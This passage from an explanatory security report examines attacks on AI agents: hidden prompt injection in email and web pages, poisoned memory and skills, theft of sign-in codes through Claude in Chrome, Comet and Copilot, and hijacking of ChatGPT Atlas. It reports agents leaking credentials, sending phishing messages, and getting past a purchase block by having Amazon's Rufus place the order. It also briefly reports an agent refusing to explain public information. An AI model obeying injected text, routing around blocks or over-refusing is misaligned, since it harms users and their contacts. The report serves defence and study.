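Chrome can restrict an extension to particular sites, and an extension restricted to claude.ai cannot read Gmail or GitHub by itself. LayerX's extension reached both through Claude. Browsers also isolate web pages and extensions so that they cannot run commands on the computer, but in the Dispatch attack, Claude Desktop ran one for the extension. If the attack also works between computers, an employer could remove every extension from a work laptop and still be exposed through the employee's browser at home.

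The argument fails completely for the flaws that Koi and Oasis Security found, because the attacker only needed the victim to open a web page.

Other companies have treated attacks by extensions as vulnerabilities. In September 2026, Forever Security published BragJack, a technique that let a malicious extension command the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. According to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome*, the extension could open local files and take screenshots in Chrome, and it made Comet summarise five emails and send the summary to another address. The Chrome and Edge flaws were fixed before publication and received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The researchers earned more than $20,000 in rewards, including $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet.

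The practical risk depends on how easily an attacker can get an extension into the browser. Gispan, in *Top 5 GenAI Tools Vulnerable to Man-in-the-Prompt Attack, Billions Could Be Affected*, gives LayerX's figures that 99% of business users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten. LayerX sells tools to control extensions, and its figures include harmless ones. Still, a harmless extension can become dangerous if someone takes over its updates. The tests prove that an extension can gain this control, but Forever Security reports no real attacks that used BragJack or the Dispatch flaw.

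LayerX recommends that Anthropic verify which program sent a message as well as which site it came from, and tie each approval to a single action so that nobody can reuse it. Until then, users can turn off "Act without asking" and cross-device Dispatch, and remove extensions that can change claude.ai. Keeping a personal Claude account off a work computer would also stop an extension at home from reaching that computer through the account.

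## Hidden instructions in email and web pages

Even without a stolen token, a route to the gateway or an extension in the user's browser, an attacker can send an email containing instructions for the agent. If the agent reads the email, the model may follow them. Developers could prevent the flaws in the previous section by checking more strictly who sent an order, but that doesn't work here because the user asked the agent to read the material.

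### How a stranger's text becomes an action

When a user asks an agent to summarise their email, one of the messages may contain an instruction meant for the agent. The user may not be able to see it. In a demonstration that Willison describes, the security company PromptArmor hid an instruction on a web page in type one pixel high.

The message joins the user's request in the model's message list, and the model uses everything in that list to predict what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the output is a tool call that carries out the sender's instruction, the runtime executes it with the user's access, and the summary the user gets may not mention the action.

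Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website typed database commands into a form and the database ran them. Developers learned to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no equivalent fix exists for language models, because they make no internal distinction between instructions and data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone with fewer rights can trick into using its rights for them.

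The attack doesn't always succeed. Researchers at Salt Labs sent a hidden instruction to a Gmail account connected to an agent called Manus, which flagged it as malicious. They concluded that Manus had started to follow the instruction before a safety mechanism stopped it. When they disguised the instruction, Manus ran their harmless test code and warned the user only afterwards, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. That flaw has since been fixed.

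Criminals have also written phishing emails meant to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The email security company Barracuda found such emails, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, but the finding does not show that any assistant obeyed them.

### Why filtering for suspicious words is not enough

David C advises against relying on a filter that scans incoming text for phrases attackers use, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Such a filter would also catch a lot of honest mail, since colleagues ask for files, shops ask customers to confirm an address, and banks write about passwords.

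The more effective attacks may contain no suspicious phrases. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says they increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of manipulation fraudsters use on people. It gives the example of an email to a ChatGPT user that reads like a routine message about a company reorganisation. Outside researchers reported this attack in 2025, and it worked in half of the tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to research a topic in that day's mail.

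A detector built on a language model can consider meaning as well as wording. But OpenAI says detectors usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the detector often lacks the necessary context. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against three detectors when the attacker could adapt to their responses.

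Even a much better detector would miss some attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) calls a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. An attacker can send many emails at almost no cost. If a filter missed one attack in twenty and each attempt were independent, someone who sent twenty different emails would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. The chance of a successful theft could be lower, because the model might still refuse to follow the instructions in an email that got through.

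Filters and training reduce the risk. David C recommends marking outside text as data, which makes injection harder, as long as nobody treats it as a cure. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and it expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI has also said prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Both could be true, since even careful people occasionally fall for scams. A later section covers the success rates developers have measured.

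### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple way to judge which agents an attacker could use to steal data. It consists of three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to text that an attacker can control;
- a way to send information out.

An agent that can search, read and send email has all three through one connector. The mailbox contains years of private correspondence and the sign-in codes and password-reset messages that the next section covers. Anyone who knows the address can put text in the mailbox, and the agent can email what it finds to the attacker.

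Removing an agent's permission to send email helps only if the agent has no other way to send data out. Willison points out that a tool that loads an image or opens a web address can also send data to an attacker's server. An agent with read-only access to a mailbox and an ordinary browser therefore still has all three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

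Companies have usually responded to such attacks by closing the specific route the data left by. That works for a product whose tools the company controls, but an OpenClaw user can connect a mailbox, a browser and a dozen skills that nobody has reviewed together. Willison advises such users to avoid the combination, which would mean giving up much of what people want from an agent. According to a 2026 Menlo report cited by TechRadar, 36% of consumers have given agents access to their email, 33% to their web browsers and 20% to financial accounts.

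The trifecta is a test for data theft only, so an agent that passes it can still do damage. An attacker doesn't need to get any information out to delete someone's mail or cancel their booking. The agent only has to read the attacker's text and be able to act on the account.

### Varonis's phishing trials

If an agent's job is to answer mail, an attacker may need only a believable request from a supposed colleague, without hiding the instruction or passing it off as the user's. The data-security company Varonis calls this agent phishing and distinguishes it from prompt injection. The model may correctly identify the request as coming from someone other than its user and still comply without checking who the sender is. The two categories overlap, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* treats prompt injection as a kind of social engineering.

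Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes four trials of an OpenClaw agent named Pinchy. Varonis gave Pinchy a Gmail inbox at an invented company and filled it with realistic messages, customer records and fake credentials. Varonis ran each trial with two sets of standing instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys* describes one as a generic set for office work and the other as a strict set designed to detect phishing. The trials used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

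| What the email asked for | Generic instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials for a company system, supposedly for a team leader | Sent cloud keys, database passwords and server logins | Also sent them |
| The latest customer list, supposedly for a colleague at home | Sent records of 247 business customers | Also sent them |
| A visit to a fake gift-card site | Opened the site and entered made-up details, then recognised the fraud | Blocked it immediately |
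| Permission for a malicious app to use the Google account | Investigated the app's site and stopped before granting access | Also stopped |

Pinchy did well when the fraud left technical traces. In the fourth trial, it extracted the address the app would send the user to, inspected the site and judged it suspicious. Both models also consistently recognised messages that impersonated Amazon's cloud service, Microsoft and Google. Varonis gave Pinchy only partial credit for the last two trials because visiting a phishing site lets the attacker show the agent more text.

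The strict instructions required Pinchy to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests, but it sent the credentials in response to a request from an outside Gmail address. In its reasoning record afterwards, Pinchy correctly identified the rule it had broken. Varonis attributes the failure to the supposed emergency in the email, but Pinchy also sent the customer list in response to a relaxed, routine request, so urgency can't be the whole explanation.

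GPT-5.4 entered information on outside sites less readily than Gemini, but an attacker posing as a colleague could fool both models. Varonis doesn't say how often it repeated each trial, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often. It also concludes that agents are better than people at spotting technical fraud and worse at judging social context, but reports no human comparison group.

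Varonis says the fixes that worked were architectural, but the first one on its list is an extra block of email safety rules in the agent's instructions, which did not fully prevent the credential leaks. The others restrict what the agent can do regardless of the model's output. They include requiring a person's approval before the agent writes to a new address, and giving it less access to company data when an outsider's email started the task. David C cites a similar principle, from an online discussion involving Willison, that a model processing someone's text should have no more rights than that person.

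### Okta's trials across several models

Researchers at Okta, which sells sign-in and identity management, tested OpenClaw with three models and found large differences in behaviour (Kirk and Daly, 2026, *Phishing the agent*). The worst leak involved no malicious instruction. The researchers asked an agent to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business, and it put every credential it held, including passwords and a GitHub token, in the email address box.

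That agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual safety restrictions. The result is a warning to people who connect such a model to real accounts, but it is weak evidence about the models most commercial agents use.

Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models often recognised suspicious requests and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. One acknowledged that it had working credentials in its context and refused to write code that would expose them. Another was too cautious and refused to explain how OpenClaw stored a session token until the researchers reminded it that the information was public.

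The caution was unreliable, though. The researchers told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to act as an IT helpdesk administrator, and it retrieved a Wi-Fi password from the Mac's keychain and sent it through Telegram. It could read the password because the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some keychain items. In another test, an agent sent the refresh token for a Gmail account through Telegram, then immediately warned that this was unsafe and that the user should revoke the token.

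In testing the newer Sonnet 4.6, the researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken over the user's Telegram account. They extracted a token in several steps, resetting the agent partway through so that it had no record of the earlier steps. This attack is closer to the stolen control channels of the previous section than to a hidden instruction in an email, because the agent had good reason to believe the messages came from its owner.

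Kirk told IT Brew that tricking agents takes "long and slow" work (*How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*). That may be true of a conversation like this one, but Varonis obtained its credentials with a single email. Okta gives no success rates, and its researchers chose different tasks for different models, so the models can't be ranked from these trials. Kirk and Daly recommend restricting what the agent can access, because it can't reveal secrets it never received.

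### Poisoned memory and skills

A hidden instruction normally loses its effect when the session ends and the runtime starts a new message list. It lasts longer if the agent copies it into a file that the runtime loads in every session. OpenClaw agents routinely write to such files because that is how they learn their owners' preferences.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens after an attacker alters these files. It divides an agent's lasting state into three kinds.

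| Kind of state | What it contains | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Long-term memory of facts and habits | A false record of past refunds made a batch of new refunds look routine |
| Identity | The agent's character and rules, and a profile of its owner | A false backup address led the agent to send credentials to the attacker |
| Capability | Skills, with their instructions and program code | A working lookup tool secretly deleted the agent's files |

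Without the poisoning, the agent refused these actions or asked for confirmation. Once poisoned, it could carry them out days later in response to an ordinary request from the owner. Deleting the original message would not change the memory file. A detector that scans newly arrived text would find nothing suspicious, because the false information is now among the agent's own notes. A poisoned skill also remains, and its code can run whenever the agent uses it. The owner has to find and remove the altered memory entry or the skill.

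The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, Stripe and the computer's files. They controlled all the accounts and used Stripe's test mode, so no money moved. They designed 12 harmful outcomes. Six were leaks of credentials, customer records, the owner's location, a passport scan, work emails and medical notes. The other six were hard-to-undo actions: cancelling subscriptions, issuing refunds, granting an outsider access to a cloud account by email, ending a contract, deleting the agent's workspace and permanently deleting mail.

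The researchers tested each model on 12 cases without poisoning and 76 with it, and averaged the results over five runs. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

| What was poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
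| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

Poisoning made every model much less safe. The first row is the least precise because it has only 12 cases per model. Opus's 10% is six successes in 60 runs.

The researchers also measured separately whether the agent would accept false entries into its long-term memory and whether it would later act on them. Opus refused a quarter of the entries, while the other three models accepted almost all of them. When the researchers put a false entry in the memory file themselves, Opus acted on it in 80% of runs, compared with 40% when the false information appeared only in the current conversation. Sonnet and Gemini also acted on false information more often when it was in the file, but its location made almost no difference for GPT-5.4.

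The figures for capability combine two very different results. When the attack was in a skill's written instructions, Sonnet followed it in 75% of runs and Opus in only 3.3%. When the attack was in the skill's program code, both models failed every time. A model normally runs a skill's code without reading it, so being able to recognise a malicious instruction doesn't help. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the code and refused to run it, which lowered its failure rate to 77.1%.

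Wang and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is structural and does not depend on the model. Their conclusion is convincing for code that the model never reads. But the choice of model clearly matters for poisoned memory and identity files, where Opus failed about half as often as Sonnet, although it was far from safe.

These percentages come from tests in which the researchers planted false memories through chat messages, installed the malicious skills themselves, and wrote the later requests that triggered the harm. They therefore don't show how likely a stranger's email is to take over an agent. A real attacker would have to plant the false memory through an email or web page, or persuade the owner to install a malicious skill, then wait for a suitable request. The hundreds of malicious skills that Koi found on ClawHub make an attack through skills plausible, but the paper doesn't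 measure how often an email would alter an agent's memory.

### Defences against poisoned state

Wang and colleagues tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack success rates under poisoning. The first added warnings about sensitive data and irreversible actions to the agent's memory, and the second added safety principles to its rules. The third was a security skill called GuardianClaw, a checklist for use before any action with serious consequences. The checks include whether the owner clearly requested the action and whether it can be undone.

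| Defence | No poisoning | Poisoned knowledge | Poisoned identity | Poisoned capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Warnings in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety principles in rules | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| GuardianClaw checklist | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist probably worked best because it made the model examine each action just before taking it, while the other two only added text that the poisoned files could contradict. It did much less against malicious code, which runs without the model examining it. The checklist also had to be loaded at the start of each session. When the researchers only installed GuardianClaw, the agent didn't use it on its own, and attacks through poisoned memory still succeeded in 71.7% of runs.

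In a fourth defence, the researchers told the agent to show its owner any proposed change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%, averaged over the four models. But the share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to 13.2% or less, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and an agent's ability to learn.

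Those figures may overstate the trade-off. An agent that proposes a change and waits for the owner's answer has done what the instruction required, and the change is lost only if the owner never answers. The main drawbacks would then be frequent interruptions and the risk that the owner approves a poisoned entry because it looks like the others. The paper does not test how well owners would distinguish poisoned entries from legitimate ones.

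## One-time codes and sign-in links read from the inbox or phone

An attacker can send instructions to an agent by email, and the same inbox usually receives the codes and links that other services send to confirm who is signing in. An attacker who gets the agent to read one of these can get into an account even if the agent never had its password.

### What a second factor is meant to prove

A password shows only that someone knows a secret. A second factor is meant to show that the person signing in also has a particular object, usually a phone. The website sends a short-lived code through one channel, such as a text message, and the user returns it through another, such as the browser. A correct code suggests that whoever is signing in controls the device that received it.

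*Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US government's standards institute NIST, allows the sign-in page and the channel that delivers the code to be on the same device, but the device must not pass information from one to the other without the user's participation. An agent that opens the mailbox, finds the code and types it into the sign-in page passes that information without the user. The website receives the right code and cannot detect that the user took no part.

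NIST also treats typing the code as a sign that the user intends to sign in, so the website loses that evidence if an agent types it. In the hotel example this does no harm, because the user asked for the booking to be changed. But the code would also have worked if a stranger's email had prompted the agent to sign in.

An agent with a mail connector uses an access token, so it can read sign-in codes even while the user is asleep. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) warn services not to treat such a token as a sign that the user is present, because it can remain valid long after they have left.

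### Email as a second channel

NIST does not allow email as a second channel for signing in because an attacker may be able to open the mailbox with only a password, intercept the message on its way or at a mail server, or redirect it, for example by falsifying the records that tell computers where to deliver mail.

If a password is enough to open the mailbox, an emailed code proves little more than that the user knows a second password. An attacker who can direct an agent already signed in to the mailbox doesn't even need that password.

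NIST writes these rules for government services, and private companies often send sign-in codes by email. The rules also have an exception for account recovery, when a user has lost their usual way of signing in. A recovery code sent by email may take the form of a link and may stay valid for 24 hours, compared with 10 minutes for one sent by text message or phone call.

If an account has two factors, NIST does not accept one emailed recovery code as enough. The user must also provide a second code obtained by a different method, use a factor they still have, or prove their identity again. The second code can be one saved when the account was opened, which NIST expects people to keep offline, perhaps on paper. A saved code protects the account much less if the user keeps it in a file or an old email that the agent can read.

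NIST also requires the service to notify the user of every recovery, through all the email addresses and phone numbers it has for notices. If its only contact for notices is the address that received the recovery code, the service must also send a letter. The letter helps protect against someone who controls the mailbox, because an agent that can delete mail could remove the emailed warning before the user sees it.

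### How a mailbox opens other accounts

Anyone who knows a user's email address can usually request a password reset from a service. The service sends a link or code to that address, and whoever uses it can set a new password. If the service uses sign-in links, an attacker only has to request one.

Access to a mailbox can therefore give access to accounts that the user never connected to the agent. The attacker can often identify these accounts from old receipts and notifications in the same mailbox. Withholding a Slack password from the agent doesn't protect the account if Slack sends a sign-in code to an inbox the agent can read.

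Criminals already obtain codes by deceiving people. KrebsOnSecurity's *Mobile Phishers Target Brokerage Accounts in Ramp and Dump Cashout Scheme* (2025) describes a seller known as Outsider, whose phishing kit includes templates for stealing brokerage passwords and one-time codes through text messages. Such a scheme works only if the victim enters the code on a fake page before it expires. If an agent can read the code, the attacker no longer has to deceive the person at that step.

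### Zenity's account takeovers through Claude in Chrome

In August 2026, Zenity published a demonstration of this attack, *Claude in Chrome*. An email from "John" invited the victim to coffee and contained hidden instructions. When the victim asked Claude to summarise recent emails, Claude followed those instructions and ran the attacker's code in the browser. The code could use the victim's open Gmail session, so it did not need the Gmail password.

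The takeovers then had three steps:

1. The attacker started a sign-in or password reset at another service, using the victim's email address.
2. The service sent a code or link to Gmail, and the attacker's code read it from the open mailbox.
3. The attacker used the code or link to complete the sign-in and obtain a session of their own.

Zenity tried this with three services.

| Service | What the attacker started | What arrived in Gmail | What the attacker gained |
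|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | A sign-in | A confirmation code | The victim's Slack account and message history |
| X | A password reset | A confirmation code | A completed reset and a signed-in session |
| Claude.ai | A sign-in without a password | A sign-in link | Past chats, uploaded files and connected services |

In the Slack test, the attacker also used Claude in Chrome. A second copy of the agent, controlled by Zenity, opened the sign-in page, entered the victim's email address and passed the bot check while the victim's copy was reading mail.

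The Claude.ai takeover could be the most damaging of the three because the account may have connectors to Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. The attacker might still reach those services through the stolen Claude session even if the victim closed the browser where the attack began.

SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click a link or open the malicious email. The victim does have to ask Claude to read the mail, which is a normal use of the product. The attack also didn't require the user to have chosen "Act without asking". According to Zenity, Claude needed approval to work on a new site but could run code on a page without it.

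These tests show that the whole chain can work, but not how often, because Zenity reports neither the number of attempts nor the share that succeeded. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result, although it describes the steps in enough detail for others to check them.

SC Media says the agent could sign in to accounts with multi-factor authentication by waiting for emailed codes. That is correct if the extra factor arrives by email. Zenity does not describe taking over an account that also required an authenticator app, a passkey or a hardware key. Its Slack and Claude.ai tests depended on those services accepting an emailed code or link alone.

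Zenity describes separate attacks in the demonstration, and the one on Google Drive also required the victim to approve a plan that included Drive. The Cloud Security Alliance later oversimplified this, writing that one request to summarise an inbox had exposed Gmail, shared the victim's Google Drive and taken over all three accounts.

### Zenity's reports and Anthropic's response

Claude in Chrome opened in beta to all paying subscribers on December 18, 2025, according to Zenity. Nine days later, Zenity sent its first report, which showed that hidden instructions could make Claude run code on any website. It sent its second report, on the account takeovers, on January 12, 2026.

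HackerOne, the company through which Anthropic receives such reports, closed the second report the next day as a duplicate of the first. On January 27, Anthropic told Zenity that the second report was not eligible for its vulnerability disclosure programme. The first report was closed the same day as "informative", a label for reports that a company has noted but does not consider vulnerabilities it needs to fix. SecurityWeek says both reports received this label, but in Zenity's timeline only the first did.

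Both attacks began with the same weakness, so it was reasonable to call the second report a duplicate when deciding what to repair. But the second report added important evidence about the harm. The first had shown only that a stranger's code could run in the victim's browser, not that it could give the stranger lasting access to other accounts. Zenity does not give Anthropic's reasons for excluding it. Anthropic may regard prompt injection as a known limitation of the model that it addresses through training and added safeguards, but the consequences for a user would be just as serious.

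When Zenity published the attacks in August, it wrote that the vulnerabilities "persist to this day" but did not say which version it had last tested. That month, Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available with an action classifier, a separate check that compares the agent's next action with the user's request before the action runs. Anthropic says the classifier covers actions such as visiting a new website or entering text into a page, and blocks those that do not match the request.

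The tests Zenity reported in December and January predate that release. Neither company seems to have published a retest of the takeovers with the new checks turned on, so the current risk is uncertain.

There is reason to expect some improvement, because summarising email doesn't normally require running program code, so a classifier that examined the attempt would have good grounds to block it. But it would have to do so before the code started. Once running, the code could read new messages without further action by Claude, and the attacker completed the sign-in on a different computer, so a check on Claude's actions would miss both steps.

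### Earlier attacks on Comet

A year before Zenity's publication, Brave showed that an agent could fetch a sign-in code for an attacker. Brave disclosed this on August 20, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Brave makes a browser that competes with Comet and was developing an agent for it at the time.

Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a demonstration in which a user opened a Reddit post and asked Perplexity's Comet to summarise it. A comment on the page contained hidden instructions, which Comet followed. It went to the user's Perplexity account, found the email address and requested a one-time password, then went to Gmail, where the user was already signed in, to get the password.

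This attack began with a public comment instead of an email, so the attacker did not need to know the victim's email address in advance, and Comet found it during the attack. Willison notes that Brave later reported that Perplexity's first fixes had failed.

The security firm Trail of Bits also tested Comet, in an audit that helped Perplexity prepare for a wider release. Its report, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), describes four prompt injection techniques. The researchers used each one to build an attack that sent the user's Gmail messages to an outside server when the user asked for a summary of a malicious page. They did not take over another account, but an attacker who can get new messages this way may also be able to get the sign-in codes in them.

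Together with Zenity's tests, this makes it unlikely that the problem is limited to one company's browser agent. The products and starting points differed, but in each case the agent read a stranger's text while a mailbox was open.

### The Copilot code leak

An assistant can expose a code even if it cannot sign in anywhere. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which employees use to search their company's emails, calendars and files. An attacker could put a request inside a link, and Copilot carried it out as soon as the victim opened the link.

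In Varonis's example, Copilot followed a request to find an email and put its subject line, which contained a six-digit security code, into the address of an image. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, it sent the subject line to the attacker through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Many services put the code in the subject line so that users can see it without opening the message, but this also means an attacker has to extract very little text.

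The link led to a genuine Microsoft address. The Next Web points out that tools that block suspicious links were therefore unlikely to stop it. Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on June 4, rated it critical and fixed it. Varonis published its account on June 15.

The attacker could start the sign-in themselves and use Copilot only to obtain the code. The timing would be harder than in Zenity's attack because the victim had to click after the code arrived and before it expired. Zenity's attack code could watch the mailbox and send each sign-in code as soon as it appeared. Varonis says the flaw it found could enable account takeovers, but it does not report completing one or finding a criminal who had.

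Criminals did exploit a related weakness at Meta that month. Tangermann reports in *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Caught Letting Hackers Steal Your 2FA Codes* that hackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to change the email address on other people's Instagram profiles, which let them complete the two-factor check and take control. The assistant belonged to Meta, so account owners could not have prevented this by limiting their own agents. But the attack worked for a similar reason: an emailed code proves only that someone can read mail at the address the service has on file.

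### Text messages on the computer

An iPhone can forward its text messages to the owner's Mac, and similar features connect Android phones to a computer. An agent that can read the messages stored on the computer, or see a notification in a screenshot, can read a sign-in code without access to the phone.

OpenClaw, for example, can connect to Apple's Messages app if the owner gives it access to the whole disk. The controls on who may talk to the agent limit which messages it answers, but they do not stop it from reading codes in files that disk access lets it open.

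A MacStories writer who sends instructions to Claude Code through iMessage uses a separate Apple account for it and has turned off text-message forwarding to the Mac that runs it. Both precautions are sensible, because the separate account keeps the agent's conversations apart from the writer's own, and turning off forwarding keeps sign-in codes texted to the phone off that Mac.

The way these features work could let an attacker obtain a text-message code through an agent and a paired phone, but there seems to be no published test or incident in which this happened. The risk therefore has less evidence behind it than the attacks on email.

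Text messages also have older weaknesses. An attacker may persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. NIST classes codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted", so a service that uses them must offer an alternative. NIST also advises that a locked phone should not display a code, but forwarding the message to an unlocked computer defeats that precaution.

### How the second factors compare

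The table covers an agent that works on the user's computer and can be misled by hidden instructions. "Relay" means using the victim's code or approval to complete a sign-in that the attacker started elsewhere.

| Second factor | Can the agent read or use it? | Can an attacker relay it? | Does it help once the session is open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed code | Yes, if it can read the mailbox | Yes | No, because the agent can also read any further code |
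| Text message shown on the desktop | Yes, if it can read the messages or the screen | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| App code kept in a password manager | Yes, if the manager is unlocked and the agent can open it | Yes, until the code expires | Only if the site asks again and the manager is locked |
| Push approval on a phone | Usually not, unless the agent can control the phone | Yes, if the user approves the attacker's sign-in | Only if the site asks again and the user refuses |
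| Passkey | There is no code to read, but an agent may be able to start a sign-in that the user then confirms | No, because it works only with the genuine site | Only if the site asks again and the user refuses |
| Hardware key that needs a touch | No, because software cannot touch it | No, if it uses the same site-bound method as a passkey | Only if the site asks again and the user does not touch it |

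Sign-in methods divide mainly into codes that a person can copy and keys that sign a response for a particular website. NIST does not consider any code that users type by hand to be resistant to phishing, because nothing ties the code to the session they meant it for. An attacker who obtains the code can pass it to the real site before it expires. With a passkey, the browser and the key use the website's verified address, so a response produced for a fake site will not work at the real one.

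If Slack had required a passkey in Zenity's test, reading Gmail would not have been enough to sign in, because the mailbox would have contained no code and the attacker's computer would not have had the key. A code generated by an app on a separate phone would also have stopped that attack, since Claude could not have read it. But an attacker could still get such a code by persuading the user to type it into a fake page.

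Keeping app codes in a password manager removes much of that separation. The manager stores the long-term secret it uses to calculate each code, often beside the password for the same account. SC Media reports that Zenity used Comet to steal every password from a user's 1Password account, change the master password and take the account's secret recovery key. The report does not mention app codes, but anyone with that much control over a vault could probably obtain the codes in it. If they copied the long-term secret, they could generate new codes until the user replaced it. Passkeys stored in the vault might also be at risk.

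Push approvals avoid this problem if they stay on the phone, but they depend on the user's judgement. NIST no longer accepts systems in which the user compares two numbers and taps to approve, because people who receive repeated requests may approve one just to stop them. It now requires the user to transfer a secret between the phone and the sign-in page. This makes accidental approval less likely, but a convincing fake page could still persuade someone to transfer the secret.

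### What a passkey cannot protect

A passkey protects an account only if the service doesn't offer an easier way in. Some services let a user who has lost a passkey recover the account with an emailed link, so an attacker who controls the mailbox can get in without the passkey. NIST's requirement for a second form of proof during recovery would help, but private services can set weaker rules. A user who adds a passkey also needs to check how the service handles recovery and whether it still accepts emailed codes.

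The larger limit is that every factor in the table protects only the sign-in. In the Cloud Security Alliance's words, "the session is the credential", so once signed in, the agent can use the open session without presenting the passkey again.

Zenity's attack on Google Drive did not need a sign-in code because the victim was already signed in. The attacker's code shared every file in the Drive with an outside account. Zenity points out that this access would remain after a password change, the end of the victim's sessions and a reset of the second factor. To end it, the owner would have to find and remove the sharing permission.

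Newer browser technology can tie a session to one device by requiring cryptographic proof along with the session cookie, so a copied cookie is useless elsewhere. NIST describes this as a way to reduce the theft of session secrets. It would make some of the infostealer attacks described earlier less profitable, but it would not have stopped the Drive attack, which took place in the victim's own browser, or the Slack takeover, in which the attacker's computer obtained a new session.

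A website can reduce the remaining risk by asking for the passkey or hardware key again before a password change, a large payment or a new sharing permission. A person then has to take part, provided the site does not accept an emailed code or link instead. The user still has to know what they are approving. Touching a simple hardware key confirms that somebody is there, but the key has no screen to show what the touch will approve, such as a hotel payment or a stranger's access to the user's files.

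## Wrong posts, purchases and deletions in the user's name

An agent can do damage in an account its user gave it access to, even if nobody steals a password or code. It may message the wrong people, buy something the user didn't want or empty a folder, and the service will carry out the request because it comes from a signed-in customer. Sometimes text written by an attacker causes this, but it can also happen without an attacker.

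### What the user can take back

How much harm a wrong action does depends largely on whether the user can reverse it.

| Action | Can the user reverse it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a draft | Yes, by deleting it before anyone sends it | Usually nothing |
| Deleting mail or files | Usually, while they are still in a bin or a backup | Permanent loss after that |
| Publishing a post | Only in part, by taking it down | Copies, screenshots and replies |
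| Messaging contacts | Rarely, because people may read a message before the user withdraws it | Whatever the recipients believed or did |
| Making a payment | Sometimes, through a cancellation, refund or card dispute | Fees, or goods delivered to someone else |
| Changing recovery settings | Yes, while the user can still get in | A way for someone else to take over the account |

Small changes can be among the most dangerous. Replacing a recovery email address changes only one field, but whoever controls the new address can then request a password reset. An agent can also delete hundreds of emails by mistake before the user looks at the screen, whereas a person may notice the error after deleting one.

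### The attacks on ChatGPT Atlas

A week after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) warned that a malicious website could trick the browser's agent into booking a hotel room, deleting files or messaging the user's contacts. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* (August 2026) demonstrated that the agent could be tricked into messaging the user's contacts and making a purchase.

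Both attacks began with a comment the researchers had planted under a post on X. The user asked Atlas to do something ordinary with the thread, such as signing up for a newsletter. The comment sent the agent to a website Zenity had built, where the text made the attacker's tasks look like part of the sign-up. Zenity calls this "intent collision" because the agent combines the user's request and the attacker's goal in a single plan.

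In the first attack, Atlas opened WhatsApp Web, read the victim's contact list and sent a phishing message to everyone on it. The recipients would have seen a message from someone they knew. In the second, Atlas went to Amazon, added goods to the basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. It would not press the purchase button, and the researchers spent a couple of days trying to get it to. Atlas then asked Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus treated the request as the customer's and bought the goods with the victim's card.

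Zenity considers Atlas the best protected of the agent browsers it has tested, but most of Atlas's protections relied on a model's judgement. Classifiers estimated whether a page looked malicious or whether the user really wanted to act on a sensitive site, and the model had instructions to confirm before sending a message. The researchers got past all of these. OpenAI had written the block on the purchase button into the program, so no text could override it. But Amazon offered another way to order, so blocking the button didn't rule out an unauthorised order.

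These were demonstrations, and Zenity reports no real victims or success rate. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary that describes the flaws as "causing significant harm", a stronger claim than Zenity's evidence supports.

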